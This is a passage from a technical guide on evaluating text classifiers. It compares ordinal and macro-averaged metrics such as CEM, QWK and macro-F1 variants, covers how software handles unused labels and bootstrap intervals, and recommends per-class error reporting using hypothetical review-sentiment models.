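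|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| Macro-F1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Within-one accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| MAE | No | Yes | No |
| Class-averaged MAE | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted kappa | No | Yes, with suitable weights | Yes, with suitable weights |
| Closeness Evaluation Measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Within-one accuracy lacks the second property because reducing an error from four steps to two does not raise the score. Weighted kappa does not always have the property either, despite its "yes". Suppose three reviews are very negative, negative and neutral, and a model labels all of them "very positive". Changing all three predictions to "positive" brings each one closer to the truth, but kappa is zero in both cases.

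Amigó and colleagues designed the Closeness Evaluation Measure (CEM) to have all three properties, provided that every class occurs in the test data. It treats two labels as close if few items lie between them. For predicted label $j$ and true label $i$, the closeness is

$$\text{prox}(j,i) = -\log_2\frac{s_j/2+m_{ji}}{N}$$

where $m_{ji}$ is the number of items in the true class and in any classes between the two. For a correct answer, $m_{ji}$ is zero. CEM adds up the closeness of all predictions and divides by the total for perfect predictions.

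Take a very positive review that a model labels "positive". There are 40 very positive reviews, and half of the 330 positive ones is 165, so the closeness is $-\log_2(205/1000)$, or 2.29. The other possible answers for the same review are:

| Predicted label | Reviews counted, of 1,000 | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 20 | 5.64 |
| Positive | 205 | 2.29 |
| Neutral | 570 | 0.81 |
| Negative | 870 | 0.20 |
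| Very negative | 985 | 0.02 |

Predicting "positive" earns about 41% of the full credit, and predicting "very negative" earns almost none. A correct "very positive" is worth more than a correct "neutral", which earns 2.32. Over the whole test set, CEM is 0.851 for A and 0.883 for B. The two end classes supply 14% of the available credit under CEM, compared with 7% under accuracy and 40% under macro-F1, so CEM gives rare classes more weight than accuracy does, but much less than the equal weight they get under macro-F1.

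The distances come from the test set, so the same predictions on the same texts can get different credit when the other texts in the set change. Amigó and colleagues argue that this is appropriate. If conference reviewers hardly ever use the strongest verdicts, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are almost opposite ends of the scale. If most reviewers take a clear stance, the two are close together. However, this dependence on the test set also makes CEM scores from different test sets hard to compare.

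The evidence that CEM works better in practice is mixed. Amigó and colleagues checked how well an improvement on each measure matched a simultaneous improvement on accuracy, rank correlation and mutual information (how much the predictions reveal about the true labels). CEM came first on four of six real datasets and within 0.01 of first on the other two. Sakai objects that the result could depend on the choice of the three reference measures. He repeatedly split the topics in each of two SemEval datasets in half and compared the system rankings from the two halves. Averaged over both datasets, CEM and accuracy gave the least consistent rankings of nine measures. He recommends linear weighted kappa or, if the comparison includes several systems that always give one label, an ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic.

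### Order and class weights are separate choices

The last column below returns to the improved version of A, which makes no mistakes in the three middle classes but still never uses the ends:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | A with a perfect middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.930 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.575 |
| Within-one accuracy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.070 |
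| Class-averaged MAE (lower is better) | 0.479 | 0.252 | 0.400 |
| QWK | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.949 |
| CEM | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.920 |

QWK and CEM both rank B above A, but they rank the improved A above B by a wider margin. A model can therefore have a QWK of 0.949 without ever predicting either end of the scale. The only measures here that still rank B above the improved A are macro-F1, which ignores order, and class-averaged MAE, which uses it, and both give every class equal weight.

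Sakai's results show the same division among real systems. He compared the rankings that different measures gave to 12 systems from SemEval-2016 and 20 from SemEval-2017, all of which labelled tweets on a five-point scale. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other:

| Measures compared | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and MAE | 0.88 | 0.86 |
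| Macro-F1 and class-averaged MAE | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy and macro-F1 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| MAE and class-averaged MAE | −0.03 | 0.48 |

Modifying accuracy or macro-F1 to account for label order changed the ranking much less than changing the class weights did. In 2016, a baseline that always answered "neutral" ranked first of 12 on mean absolute error (MAE) but tenth on class-averaged MAE.

QWK also hides differences in NEPSEE that macro-F1 shows. Baral and colleagues report nearly equal QWK for Claude Opus 5.5 (0.903) and the encoder NepBERTa (0.897), although Claude leads by 0.12 on macro-F1. MuRIL, the encoder with an F1 of zero on "strongly positive", ranks last of the 17 models on macro-F1 but twelfth on QWK.

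Using the order of the labels in training did not reliably help either. Baral and colleagues added the expected distance from the true label to the training loss. NepBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 0.721 to 0.746, which is within the variation between training runs, but the macro-F1 of another encoder, IndicBERTv2, fell from 0.734 to 0.691.

### When annotators are one step apart

When a model's label is one step away from the annotator's, a second annotator might have agreed with the model. The two NEPSEE annotators chose the same five-point label for 49.5% of sentences and neighbouring labels for most of the rest. Their unweighted kappa was only 0.289, but their QWK was 0.627. One annotator chose a positive label and the other a negative label for only 2.4% of sentences.

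Merging the strong labels with the mild ones raises agreement to 65.5%, so the annotators differed only in intensity on 16% of the sentences. In most of the other disagreements, exactly one annotator chose "neutral". A model with an accuracy of 0.50 against one annotator's labels would therefore be doing about as well as the other annotator, even though that score looks poor.

The disagreement was partly systematic. The first annotator labelled 13.1% of the sentences "strongly positive" and the second only 3.7%. A model that copied the second annotator perfectly could have a recall of at most 28% on "strongly positive" when scored against the first, and it would seem to underuse the top of the scale. Knowing how often each annotator used an intensity class therefore helps in judging a model that misses it.

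Lenient scoring accepts either label on the 104 mixed test sentences, where the annotators differed only in intensity, so it doesn't show which intensity a model prefers. The models' accuracy on these sentences is also nearly the same. Subtracting the strict correct answers from the lenient ones shows that Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 104 right and MuRIL got about 100. The mixed sentences affect macro-F1 more, because a model that uses the strong labels gets extra correct answers in those rare classes. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads MuRIL by 0.30 on lenient macro-F1 but by only 0.19 on strict macro-F1.

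Strict scoring removes the sentences on which annotators disagreed about the boundary between mild and strong, so it hides how a model behaves near that boundary. It also leaves very few extreme sentences. Two annotators can agree by chance, so a label they agree on is better evidence than a single annotator's label but can still be wrong.

We can use the lenient scores to estimate how many errors concern intensity alone. The language models labelled each sentence once, so their three-class answers should be the same answers with the strong and mild labels merged. An answer that is wrong on five points but right on three then has the right polarity and the wrong intensity:

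| Model | Wrong on five points, lenient | Wrong on three classes | Wrong only in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 52 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 | 54 | 56 |

Lenient scoring accepts either intensity on the mixed sentences, so every error in the last column is on a sentence where both annotators chose the same intensity. Disagreement between the annotators can't explain these errors, which account for almost all of the difference between the three models. But the benchmark leaves out sentences where the annotators disagreed about polarity, so we can't use it to measure how much of the confusion between "neutral" and its neighbours on ordinary tweets is model error.

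### Errors that all go one way

The direction of neighbour errors matters when someone averages the labels. Suppose two models label our 1,000 reviews perfectly except for 40 of the 400 neutral ones. The first labels 20 of these "negative" and 20 "positive", while the second labels all 40 "positive". Both have an accuracy of 0.960, a within-one accuracy of 100%, an MAE of 0.040, a class-averaged MAE of 0.020 and a QWK of 0.975. Their CEM scores differ by only 0.001.

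The true average rating is 3.15. The first model's errors cancel out, so its average is also 3.15, but the second model's average is 3.19. Labelling more reviews would not remove the difference, because errors in one direction shift the average by the same amount in a sample of any size. Only random errors tend to cancel as the sample grows.

Errors towards the middle can cancel in the overall average but still distort comparisons. Model A moves 30 very negative reviews up one label and 40 very positive ones down one, so its overall average of 3.13 is close to the true one. But if one product had only very positive reviews and another only very negative ones, A would rate them 4 and 2 instead of 5 and 1, which halves the difference between them. The mean signed error (the average of predicted label minus true label) shows this distortion when calculated for each class. For A, it is +1 on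 very negative reviews and −1 on very positive ones, but only −0.02 overall.

In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read about 10,000 comments by baseball fans and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the game. With GPT-4.1, 67% of predictions were within one point of the fan's rating. In earlier work on the same surveys, they had found that 86% of the large errors were underestimates. These were concentrated among fans who complained about things like queues or parking but still rated the day highly. Such underestimates would lower the average predicted rating of any team whose fans often mention these problems.

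Instructing the model not to over-penalise isolated complaints raised within-one agreement only to 69%. Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, attribute much of the remaining gap to information missing from the comments, because fans write about what went wrong but rate the whole experience. They acknowledge that the same pattern could appear if the model were biased towards low scores or if fans inflated their ratings. The model's average score would be lower than the fans' average in each case, but only the bias would be an error by the model.

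## Where macro-F1 itself misleads

Macro-F1 gives a low score to a model that never predicts the rare classes, which accuracy can fail to do, but it has problems of its own. Two different formulas share the name, software packages treat unused labels differently, and a few items in a small class can decide a ranking. Macro-F1 also changes with the class frequencies, and its equal class weights may not reflect how harmful each error is.

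### Two formulas with one name

The usual formula calculates F1 for each class and then averages the results. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines the two averages:

$$\text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

Here $\bar P$ is macro precision, the unweighted mean of the class precisions, and $\bar R$ is macro recall. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the mean of the class F1 scores, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The difference can approach 0.5, or 0.48 with five classes. One of their examples comes close to that limit:

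| True class | Predicted a | Predicted b | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| b | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

This classifier gets 98% of the items wrong, and its mean class F1 is 0.02. But its precision and recall both average 0.505 across the two classes, so the F1 of those averages is also 0.505. The F1 of averages is much higher because it combines class a's perfect recall with class b's perfect precision, although neither class has both. If the 10,000 errors were split evenly between the two classes, both formulas would give 0.02.

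The two formulas for macro-F1, the mean of the class F1 scores and the F1 of average precision and average recall, can rank models differently. Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. One model labels 55 of each correctly and scores 0.55 on both formulas. Another labels only 10 of the positive reviews correctly and labels everything else negative. It also gets 110 reviews right, but it scores 0.44 on the first formula, which ranks it below the first model, and 0.64 on the second, which ranks it above.

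Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores of the classes. The alternative, the F1 of averages, is the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, and it rewards models whose errors mostly go in one direction. Opitz later partly defends the F1 of averages. Macro precision is macro recall with the true and predicted labels swapped, so the formula treats the model and the human labeller as two annotators of equal standing.

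The choice of formula hardly matters for models A and B. A scores 0.500 on both formulas, while B scores 0.703 on one and 0.712 on the other. Opitz reports a case where it mattered more, in which a team in a SemEval competition trained and validated its system with one formula without knowing that the organisers used the other.

### Labels that a model never uses

A's macro-F1 of 0.500 includes an F1 of zero for each end of the scale. Its precision on those classes is 0/0, and an evaluator might decide to leave undefined values out of the average. That leaves only the three middle classes, and A overtakes B:

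| Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean class F1, unused labels count as zero | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| Mean class F1, unused labels dropped | 0.833 | 0.703 |
| F1 of averages, undefined precisions count as zero | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| F1 of averages, undefined precisions dropped | 0.631 | 0.712 |

The R package yardstick, developed by tidymodels, removes undefined class values from the average and prints a warning, according to its documentation for precision. A test file for the package's F1 function, *tests/testthat/_snaps/class-f_meas.md*, shows the same behaviour. The warning there also gives the number of true items in each dropped class, so an attentive user can spot the problem. The change list for version 1.4.0, which tidymodels (2026) released in April, mentions no change to this rule. Macro averaging is the default with more than two classes, according to the *f_meas* reference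 page, so users can get this version of macro-F1 without choosing any option.

scikit-learn calculates F1 from the counts, so it gives A a zero for both unused labels and a macro-F1 of 0.500. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.functional.multiclass_f1_score* also replaces an undefined F1 with zero. However, its default is micro-F1, so a researcher who doesn't change that setting gets accuracy.

Dropping an undefined precision is reasonable when only precision is being measured, because there is no evidence of how reliable a label is if the model never used it. But F1 also covers recall, and A missed every item in both classes. Dropping the classes can even penalise a correct answer. If A labelled one very negative review correctly, that class would return to the average with an F1 of 0.06, and A's macro-F1 would fall from 0.833 to 0.642.

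### Absent classes and invalid replies

Macro-F1 can also mislead when a class is missing from the test data. Suppose a test set has no very negative reviews, and two models both have an F1 of about 0.80 on each of the other four classes, but one of them predicts "very negative" once. By default, scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in either the true or the predicted labels, so it divides the sum of that model's F1 scores by five and the other's by four. That single prediction leaves the first model with a macro-F1 of about 0.64, compared with about 0.80 for the other.

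The user can prevent this by giving the function a list of the labels that occur in the test data. The mistaken prediction still counts as a miss for the review's true class. Listing every label in the scheme also gives both models the same denominator, but it lowers both scores because the absent class counts as zero, as the absent categories did in the study of hydropower documents.

Invalid replies can have the same effect. If an evaluator records a refusal as "invalid", this becomes a sixth label with no true items and an F1 of zero. One refusal on a review that B would have got wrong anyway lowers B's macro-F1 from 0.703 to 0.586.

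von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, avoided this problem. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo to sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories. When a model named no category or more than one, they recorded the prediction as "NA" and kept the item, so it counted as a miss for its true category. They did not include "NA" as a class in the average.

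This choice had a large effect on the category "no reason", which human coders used for answers such as "don't know" and "???". With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o failed to classify 219 of these 359 answers. The study's confusion matrix gives a recall of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.35. Dropping the unclassified answers would have raised recall to 0.96 and F1 to 0.48.

Llama and Mistral never assigned some of the categories under certain prompts, so von der Heyde and colleagues could not calculate F1 for those categories. Dropping one such category from the average instead of counting its F1 as zero raises macro-F1 by about 5% when there are 22 categories and by 25% when there are five.

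### Small classes and sampling noise

Only seven test sentences in the Nepali benchmark NEPSEE are purely "strongly negative". If a model has never used that label, its first correct answer raises five-class macro-F1 by 0.05. If it has used the label seven times and been right three times, one more correct answer adds about 0.02. Either answer raises accuracy by less than 0.003.

Seven items are also too few to estimate well how a model would do on other texts. If it gets three of them right, its recall is 0.43, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.75.

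A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two models' scores might vary with the choice of test items. From a test set of 1,000 reviews, the evaluator draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator scores both models on this resample and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Using the same resample for both models matters because a resample with many hard reviews tends to lower both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference.

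Model B leads model A by 0.203 on macro-F1, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.25. A leads B by 0.012 on accuracy, with an interval of about −0.008 to 0.032. Both intervals use a large-sample approximation. B's lead on macro-F1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but A's lead on accuracy could easily be.

These intervals are much less reliable when a class has only a few items. If a class has one item, about 37% of resamples won't contain it, and with three items about 5% won't. The interval then depends partly on how the software scores absent classes. An evaluator can resample within each class to keep the class sizes fixed, but the interval then leaves out uncertainty about how common the classes are.

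A bootstrap also can't produce correct answers that the model never gave. If a model misses all seven strongly negative sentences, its F1 on that class is zero in every resample, which makes the result look certain. But a model that recognises 35% of such sentences in general would miss all seven about one time in twenty. The bootstrap also leaves out other sources of variation, such as a different training run or prompt, or mistakes in the human labels.

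The remedy is more items from the rare class. Estimating a recall near 0.50 to within 0.10 takes about 96 items. If strongly negative sentences are as rare as in the NEPSEE test set, a random sample would need around 6,600 sentences to include that many. Collecting extra examples of the rare class takes less work, but it changes the class frequencies, which macro-F1 depends on.

### Class frequencies still matter

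Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight in the average, but each class's score depends on the size of the other classes. B labels 35 of the 330 positive reviews "very positive". If there were ten times as many positive reviews and B mislabeled the same share of them, it would make 350 of these errors, and its precision on "very positive" would fall.

Opitz suggests removing this effect by rescaling the confusion matrix so that every class has the same size. This raises B's macro-F1 from 0.703 to 0.748 and lowers A's from 0.500 to 0.399. Macro recall doesn't change, because each class's recall depends only on the items in that class.

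Class frequencies can affect which model has the higher macro-F1. Suppose very negative and very positive reviews become rarer by the same factor, while each model's error rates on each class stay the same. Once these two classes together make up less than about 0.35% of the reviews, A has the higher macro-F1, even though it never predicts either class. B still finds most of the reviews in these classes, but its false positives now greatly outnumber them, so its F1 on both classes is close to zero.

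Macro-F1's dependence on class frequencies can be useful. Someone who reads every review labelled "very negative" needs to know how many of those labels are wrong at the class frequencies in their own data. But the dependence also means macro-F1 scores from test sets with different class frequencies aren't comparable, and macro-F1 doesn't treat classes equally in every sense.

Opitz sets out five properties that help to separate these meanings:

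- Monotonicity: adding a correct answer never lowers the score, and adding an error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the effect of an answer can depend on which class is involved.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of scores for the individual classes.
- Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same if class sizes change but the model treats each class as before.
- Chance correction: the highest score that random guessing can expect depends only on the number of classes.

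| Score | Monotonicity | Class sensitivity | Decomposability | Prevalence invariance | Chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macro-F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 of averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kappa | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Matthews correlation | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

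A metric with more of these properties is not necessarily better. Opitz chose the last four to capture what people expect from a macro score, so accuracy was bound to lack them.

Macro-F1 also corrects for chance less well than macro recall does. On our five-point test set, guessing each label as often as it occurs gives an expected macro-F1 of 0.200, guessing all five labels equally often gives about 0.167, and always answering "neutral" gives 0.114. The expected macro recall is 0.200 for all three strategies. A model can therefore raise its macro-F1 by matching the class frequencies of the test set, even if its answers don't depend on the texts.

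### Macro recall, weighted F1, kappa and Matthews correlation

The main alternatives do not agree about A and B either:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.798 | A |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.716 | 0.710 | A |
| Matthews correlation | 0.719 | 0.711 | A |
| Weighted F1 | 0.781 | 0.802 | B |
| Macro-F1 | 0.500 | 0.703 | B |
| Macro recall | 0.521 | 0.748 | B |
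| Geometric mean of the recalls | 0 | 0.745 | B |

Macro recall has all five of Opitz's properties, but it can hide many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and a model finds all 10 but also flags 99 harmless ones. Its macro recall is 0.95, yet 91% of its flags are wrong. Its macro-F1 is only 0.56, which is a better warning for anyone who has to act on the flags.

Opitz points out that class recalls can still be used to estimate precision elsewhere. For each class, the estimate is

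$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{\text{recall}\times\text{expected share of the class}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

If 10% of comments on another site were hateful, the same model would flag all of those and 10% of the rest, or 19% of all comments. Its precision would be 0.10/0.19, or 0.53. These figures hold only if hateful and harmless comments are about as easy to recognise on both sites.

The geometric mean of the $K$ class recalls is the $K$th root of their product. It is zero if a model gets nothing right in even one class, so it exposes collapse. But a model with zero recall on one class of five scores the same as a model with zero recall on all five.

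The tidymodels guide to multiclass averaging suggests that weighting by class frequency, as weighted F1 does, may make more sense when classes are very unequal. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, partly because a correct answer can lower it. For example, a model that labels reviews positive or negative might get 900 of 1,000 positive reviews and five of ten negative reviews right. Adding an eleventh negative review that the model labels correctly raises accuracy and macro-F1, but lowers weighted F1 from 0.9364 to 0.9357, because it gives slightly more weight to the negative class, where the model's F1 is very low.

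Kappa and the Matthews correlation both start from the accuracy expected by chance. Let $q_k$ be the predicted share of class $k$ and $\pi_k$ its true share. Then

$$e=\sum_k \pi_kq_k \qquad \text{kappa}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-e}{1-e}$$

$$\text{Matthews correlation}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-e}{\sqrt{\left(1-\sum_k q_k^2\right)\left(1-\sum_k \pi_k^2\right)}}$$

Chance accuracy is 0.330 for A and 0.304 for B, so B improves on chance by more (0.494 compared with 0.480). But kappa divides this improvement by the largest one possible, which is also greater for B (0.696 compared with 0.670), and A has the slightly higher kappa. Correcting for chance therefore doesn't ensure that a model will score lower for never using two labels.

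Nor do these two scores always side with accuracy. Gösgens and colleagues ranked seven classifiers on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment labels. Flair+ELMo, a neural classifier, came first on all the scores below. The next four changed places:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Kappa | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair+BERT | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
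| Support vector machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logistic regression | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| FastText | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here kappa gives the same ranking as macro recall, while the Matthews correlation stays closer to accuracy. Overall, accuracy and F1 disagree moderately on this dataset. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) tested eight classifiers on it and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two scores.

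Gösgens and colleagues advise against averaging two-class scores such as F1 over several classes. They prefer the Matthews correlation or symmetric balanced accuracy, their name for the mean of macro recall and macro precision. One of their reasons is that each measure gives random predictions the same expected score however often they use each label, as long as they use more than one. If undefined precisions count as zero, symmetric balanced accuracy is 0.501 for A and 0.714 for B, so it ranks B higher, whereas the Matthews correlation ranks A higher.

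They also prove that no score for two classes can simultaneously reward every correction, give random predictions a constant expected value, and work as a distance between sets of labels. Choosing a score therefore means deciding which of these properties matter for the task.

### The cost of errors and the case for accuracy

Macro-F1's weights depend on the label scheme and the class counts, which may not reflect how serious an error is. On a five-point sentiment scale, the two negative labels together carry 40% of the weight and "neutral" carries 20%. Merging each strong label with its mild neighbour gives "negative" and "neutral" a third each, although the consequences of misreading a review haven't changed. The gain from a single correct answer also depends on the class counts, regardless of how much that answer matters to the user.

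We can choose between A and B directly by comparing how bad each kind of error is. B gets 48 more extreme reviews right than A and 60 more mild ones wrong. If missing an extreme review is more than 1.25 times as bad as mislabelling a mild one, B is the better choice on this test set. If it is less than 1.25 times as bad, A is better. A company that wants to find furious customers would probably choose B, but it can't use macro-F1 to work out whether missing an extreme review is 1.1 or 10 times as bad.

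Accuracy is the right score if the test data have the same mix of texts as the intended use and all errors are equally bad. It then estimates how often the model will be wrong, which is what the user wants to know. Choosing B for its macro-F1 would then mean accepting 12 more errors per 1,000 reviews for no benefit. Accuracy also avoids undefined class scores, and a single item can't change it by more than $1/N$.

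Both conditions have to hold, and the first can easily fail, since a small rise in the share of extreme reviews would put B ahead of A on accuracy. Opitz therefore advises researchers to compare the class frequencies in their test data with those they expect in use, and to rely more on macro scores when unsure what to expect. The second condition fails whenever the classifier's purpose is to find rare cases, as in screening for suicide risk. Even when both conditions hold, a small lead like A's may be noise.

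Researchers seldom make this kind of argument. Opitz examined 42 papers describing SemEval classification tasks from five recent years, in which macro-F1 was the most common score. Of these, 31 gave no reason for their choice of metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Six gave a weak argument and five a sensible one. (The paper prints the last share as 10.9%, but five of 42 is 11.9%.) Only ten papers gave a formula, so it was sometimes hard to tell which version of macro-F1 the organisers had used.

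Deciding whether an argument is weak or sensible takes judgement, but the count of 31 papers with no real argument doesn't depend on that decision. The usual weak argument was that the classes were imbalanced. Researchers have given that reason for choosing macro-F1, the Matthews correlation and even accuracy alongside macro-F1, so it can't explain why they preferred one score to another.

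## How to report per-class errors when comparing models

A comparison of classifiers should open with the formula of its main metric and the reason for choosing it, so that readers know which errors matter for the task. It should then report which labels each model gets wrong and which labels it gives instead, because neither accuracy nor macro-F1 contains that information.

Current reporting guidelines include little about per-class errors. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduces *GUIDE-LLM*, a consensus-based checklist whose core items cover the exact prompts, human validation and the handling of unusable outputs. Comparing models is an optional item, and no item covers errors by class, so a study could complete the whole checklist and report only accuracy. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation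 for Strategy Research* (2026) also covers how often the labels change and how far different models agree. Opitz comes closer to what a comparison needs, recommending accuracy alongside macro recall and, if there are few classes, the recall for each class.

### Items for any set of labels

As before, $s_k$ is the support of class $k$, $p_k$ is the number of times a model predicts it, $c_k$ is the number of those predictions that are correct, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of items with true label $i$ and predicted label $j$.

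| Item | Formula | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric, with the reason for it | Written out in full | A score that doesn't fit the task, or a different formula under the same name |
| Support and predicted share | $s_k$ and $p_k/N$ | Labels that a model uses too often or too rarely |
| Labels never used | Classes with $s_k>0$ and $p_k=0$ | Class collapse |
| Precision, recall and F1 by class | $c_k/p_k$, $c_k/s_k$ and $2c_k/(p_k+s_k)$ | False alarms and misses |
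| Confusion matrix | $n_{ij}$ and $n_{ij}/s_i$ | Which label the model gives instead |

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) uses precision minus recall as a warning sign. Both fractions have the same numerator, $c_k$, so precision is higher exactly when the model predicts a class less often than it occurs. On news reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46 for government attacks on civilians, so it used that label only about half as often as the class occurred. The warning sign fails for a label the model never uses, because precision is then undefined, so unused labels need their own line.

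Per-class scores are easier to read when the classes are listed from most to least common, with counts beside the scores. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) reports scores and counts for models that classify terrorist attacks, including ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on texts about conflict, and Confli-mBERT, a general encoder that Meher fine-tuned. Meher concludes that the differences between these two models are concentrated in three rare categories that make up 1.7% of the test labels. But the counts also show a large difference for assassinations, which make up 7.4% of the labels. ConfliBERT correctly identifies 483 more assassinations than Confli-mBERT, compared with 191 more events in the three rare categories combined. A researcher who relied on Meher's conclusion could therefore choose the wrong model for studying assassinations.

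The confusion matrix needs both counts and row percentages. Percentages make classes of different sizes comparable, while counts show whether "50%" means one item of two or 150 of 300. Wang and Li (2026) print each count above its row percentage in *Beyond Hard Labels*.

Authors should also generate the numbers in the text from the same file as the tables. In Meher's error table, Confli-mBERT labels 641 kidnappings as armed assaults and ConfliBERT labels 107. The text gives 140 for Confli-mBERT and 229 for ConfliBERT, so the table and the text are inconsistent about which model makes this mistake more often.

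A confusion matrix shows which classes a model confuses, but not why. Tai and Li read five to ten texts for each frequent confusion and decide whether the model broke a clear rule, the written rules were faulty, the human label was wrong, or the case needed a rule that didn't exist. Many of the missed attacks on civilians turned out to be a problem with the human labels, which differed between near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses.

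In a second dataset, of statements about European Council summits, the rules were at fault. The category "descriptive" had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.82. One rule assigned it to statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do, even if they also gave somebody credit, but another rule allowed credit for future actions. After Tai and Li clarified the rules, macro-F1 on new texts rose from 0.651 to 0.679. The gain came from the three categories whose statements had been misclassified as "descriptive". The F1 of "descriptive" itself fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605.

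### Items for ordered labels

For an ordered scale, number the labels from 1 to $K$ and let $m=(K+1)/2$ be the midpoint, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The rates of one-step errors in each direction are

$$\text{up}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}n_{i,i+1}\qquad\qquad \text{down}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{K}n_{i,i-1}$$

A large difference between them means that the model leans one way, which shifts any average of its labels.

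An error goes towards the middle if the predicted label is closer to the midpoint than the true label is:

$$\text{towards the middle}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{|j-m|<|i-m|}n_{ij}$$

Reversing the inequality gives the rate of errors away from the middle. A few errors are neither toward the middle nor away from it, such as labelling a negative review "positive", because both labels are one step from the middle.

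Reports should state the denominator of each error rate. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5's rate of errors towards the middle of the scale on clock drawings as 34.0%, and their test statistic implies that they divided by all 597 drawings. Dividing by the number of errors would give a much higher figure. The rate also depends on how many test items lie at the ends of the scale, so it is comparable only between models that labelled the same items.

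Recall at the two ends, $n_{11}/s_1$ and $n_{KK}/s_K$, shows directly whether a model recognises extreme cases. The last item is the rate of severe errors. Baral and colleagues define a severe error in their Nepali benchmark, NEPSEE, as a prediction with the opposite polarity to the true label. For a scale with a neutral midpoint, the rate is

$$\text{severe errors}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i-m)(j-m)<0}n_{ij}$$

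This rate can rank models differently from accuracy. MuRIL is more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 479 test sentences, but it reverses the polarity of about 12 of them, compared with about three for Gemini. On scales without polarity, such as essay grades, authors can count a prediction as a severe error if it is at least two or three steps from the correct label, provided they choose the threshold before they see the results.

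### The report for Models A and B

Models A and B are the two hypothetical classifiers of 1,000 reviews. Cells with five figures list them in order from "very negative" to "very positive". The rows for each true class together contain the whole confusion matrix, and the percentage correct is that class's recall.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Macro-F1** (mean of class F1 scores, zero for unused labels) | 0.500 | 0.703 |
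| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Labels never used | Very negative, very positive | None |
| Predicted share, % (true share 3 / 20 / 40 / 33 / 4) | 0 / 22.5 / 42 / 35.5 / 0 | 4.5 / 18 / 42 / 29.2 / 6.3 |
| Precision | undefined / 0.76 / 0.83 / 0.82 / undefined | 0.44 / 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.44 |
| F1 | 0 / 0.80 / 0.85 / 0.85 / 0 | 0.53 / 0.76 / 0.85 / 0.82 / 0.54 |
| 30 very negative reviews | 0 correct (0%), 30 negative (100%) | 20 correct (67%), 10 negative (33%) |
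| 200 negative reviews | 170 correct (85%), 30 neutral (15%) | 145 correct (72.5%), 25 very negative (12.5%), 30 neutral (15%) |
| 400 neutral reviews | 350 correct (87.5%), 25 negative (6.25%), 25 positive (6.25%) | 350 correct (87.5%), 25 negative (6.25%), 25 positive (6.25%) |
| 330 positive reviews | 290 correct (88%), 40 neutral (12%) | 255 correct (77%), 40 neutral (12%), 35 very positive (11%) |
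| 40 very positive reviews | 0 correct (0%), 40 positive (100%) | 28 correct (70%), 12 positive (30%) |
| One-step errors, up / down | 8.5% / 10.5% | 10.0% / 10.2% |
| Errors towards / away from the middle | 14.0% / 5.0% | 9.2% / 11.0% |
| Recall at the two ends | 0 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Reversed polarity | 0% | 0% |

The text beside the table could read:

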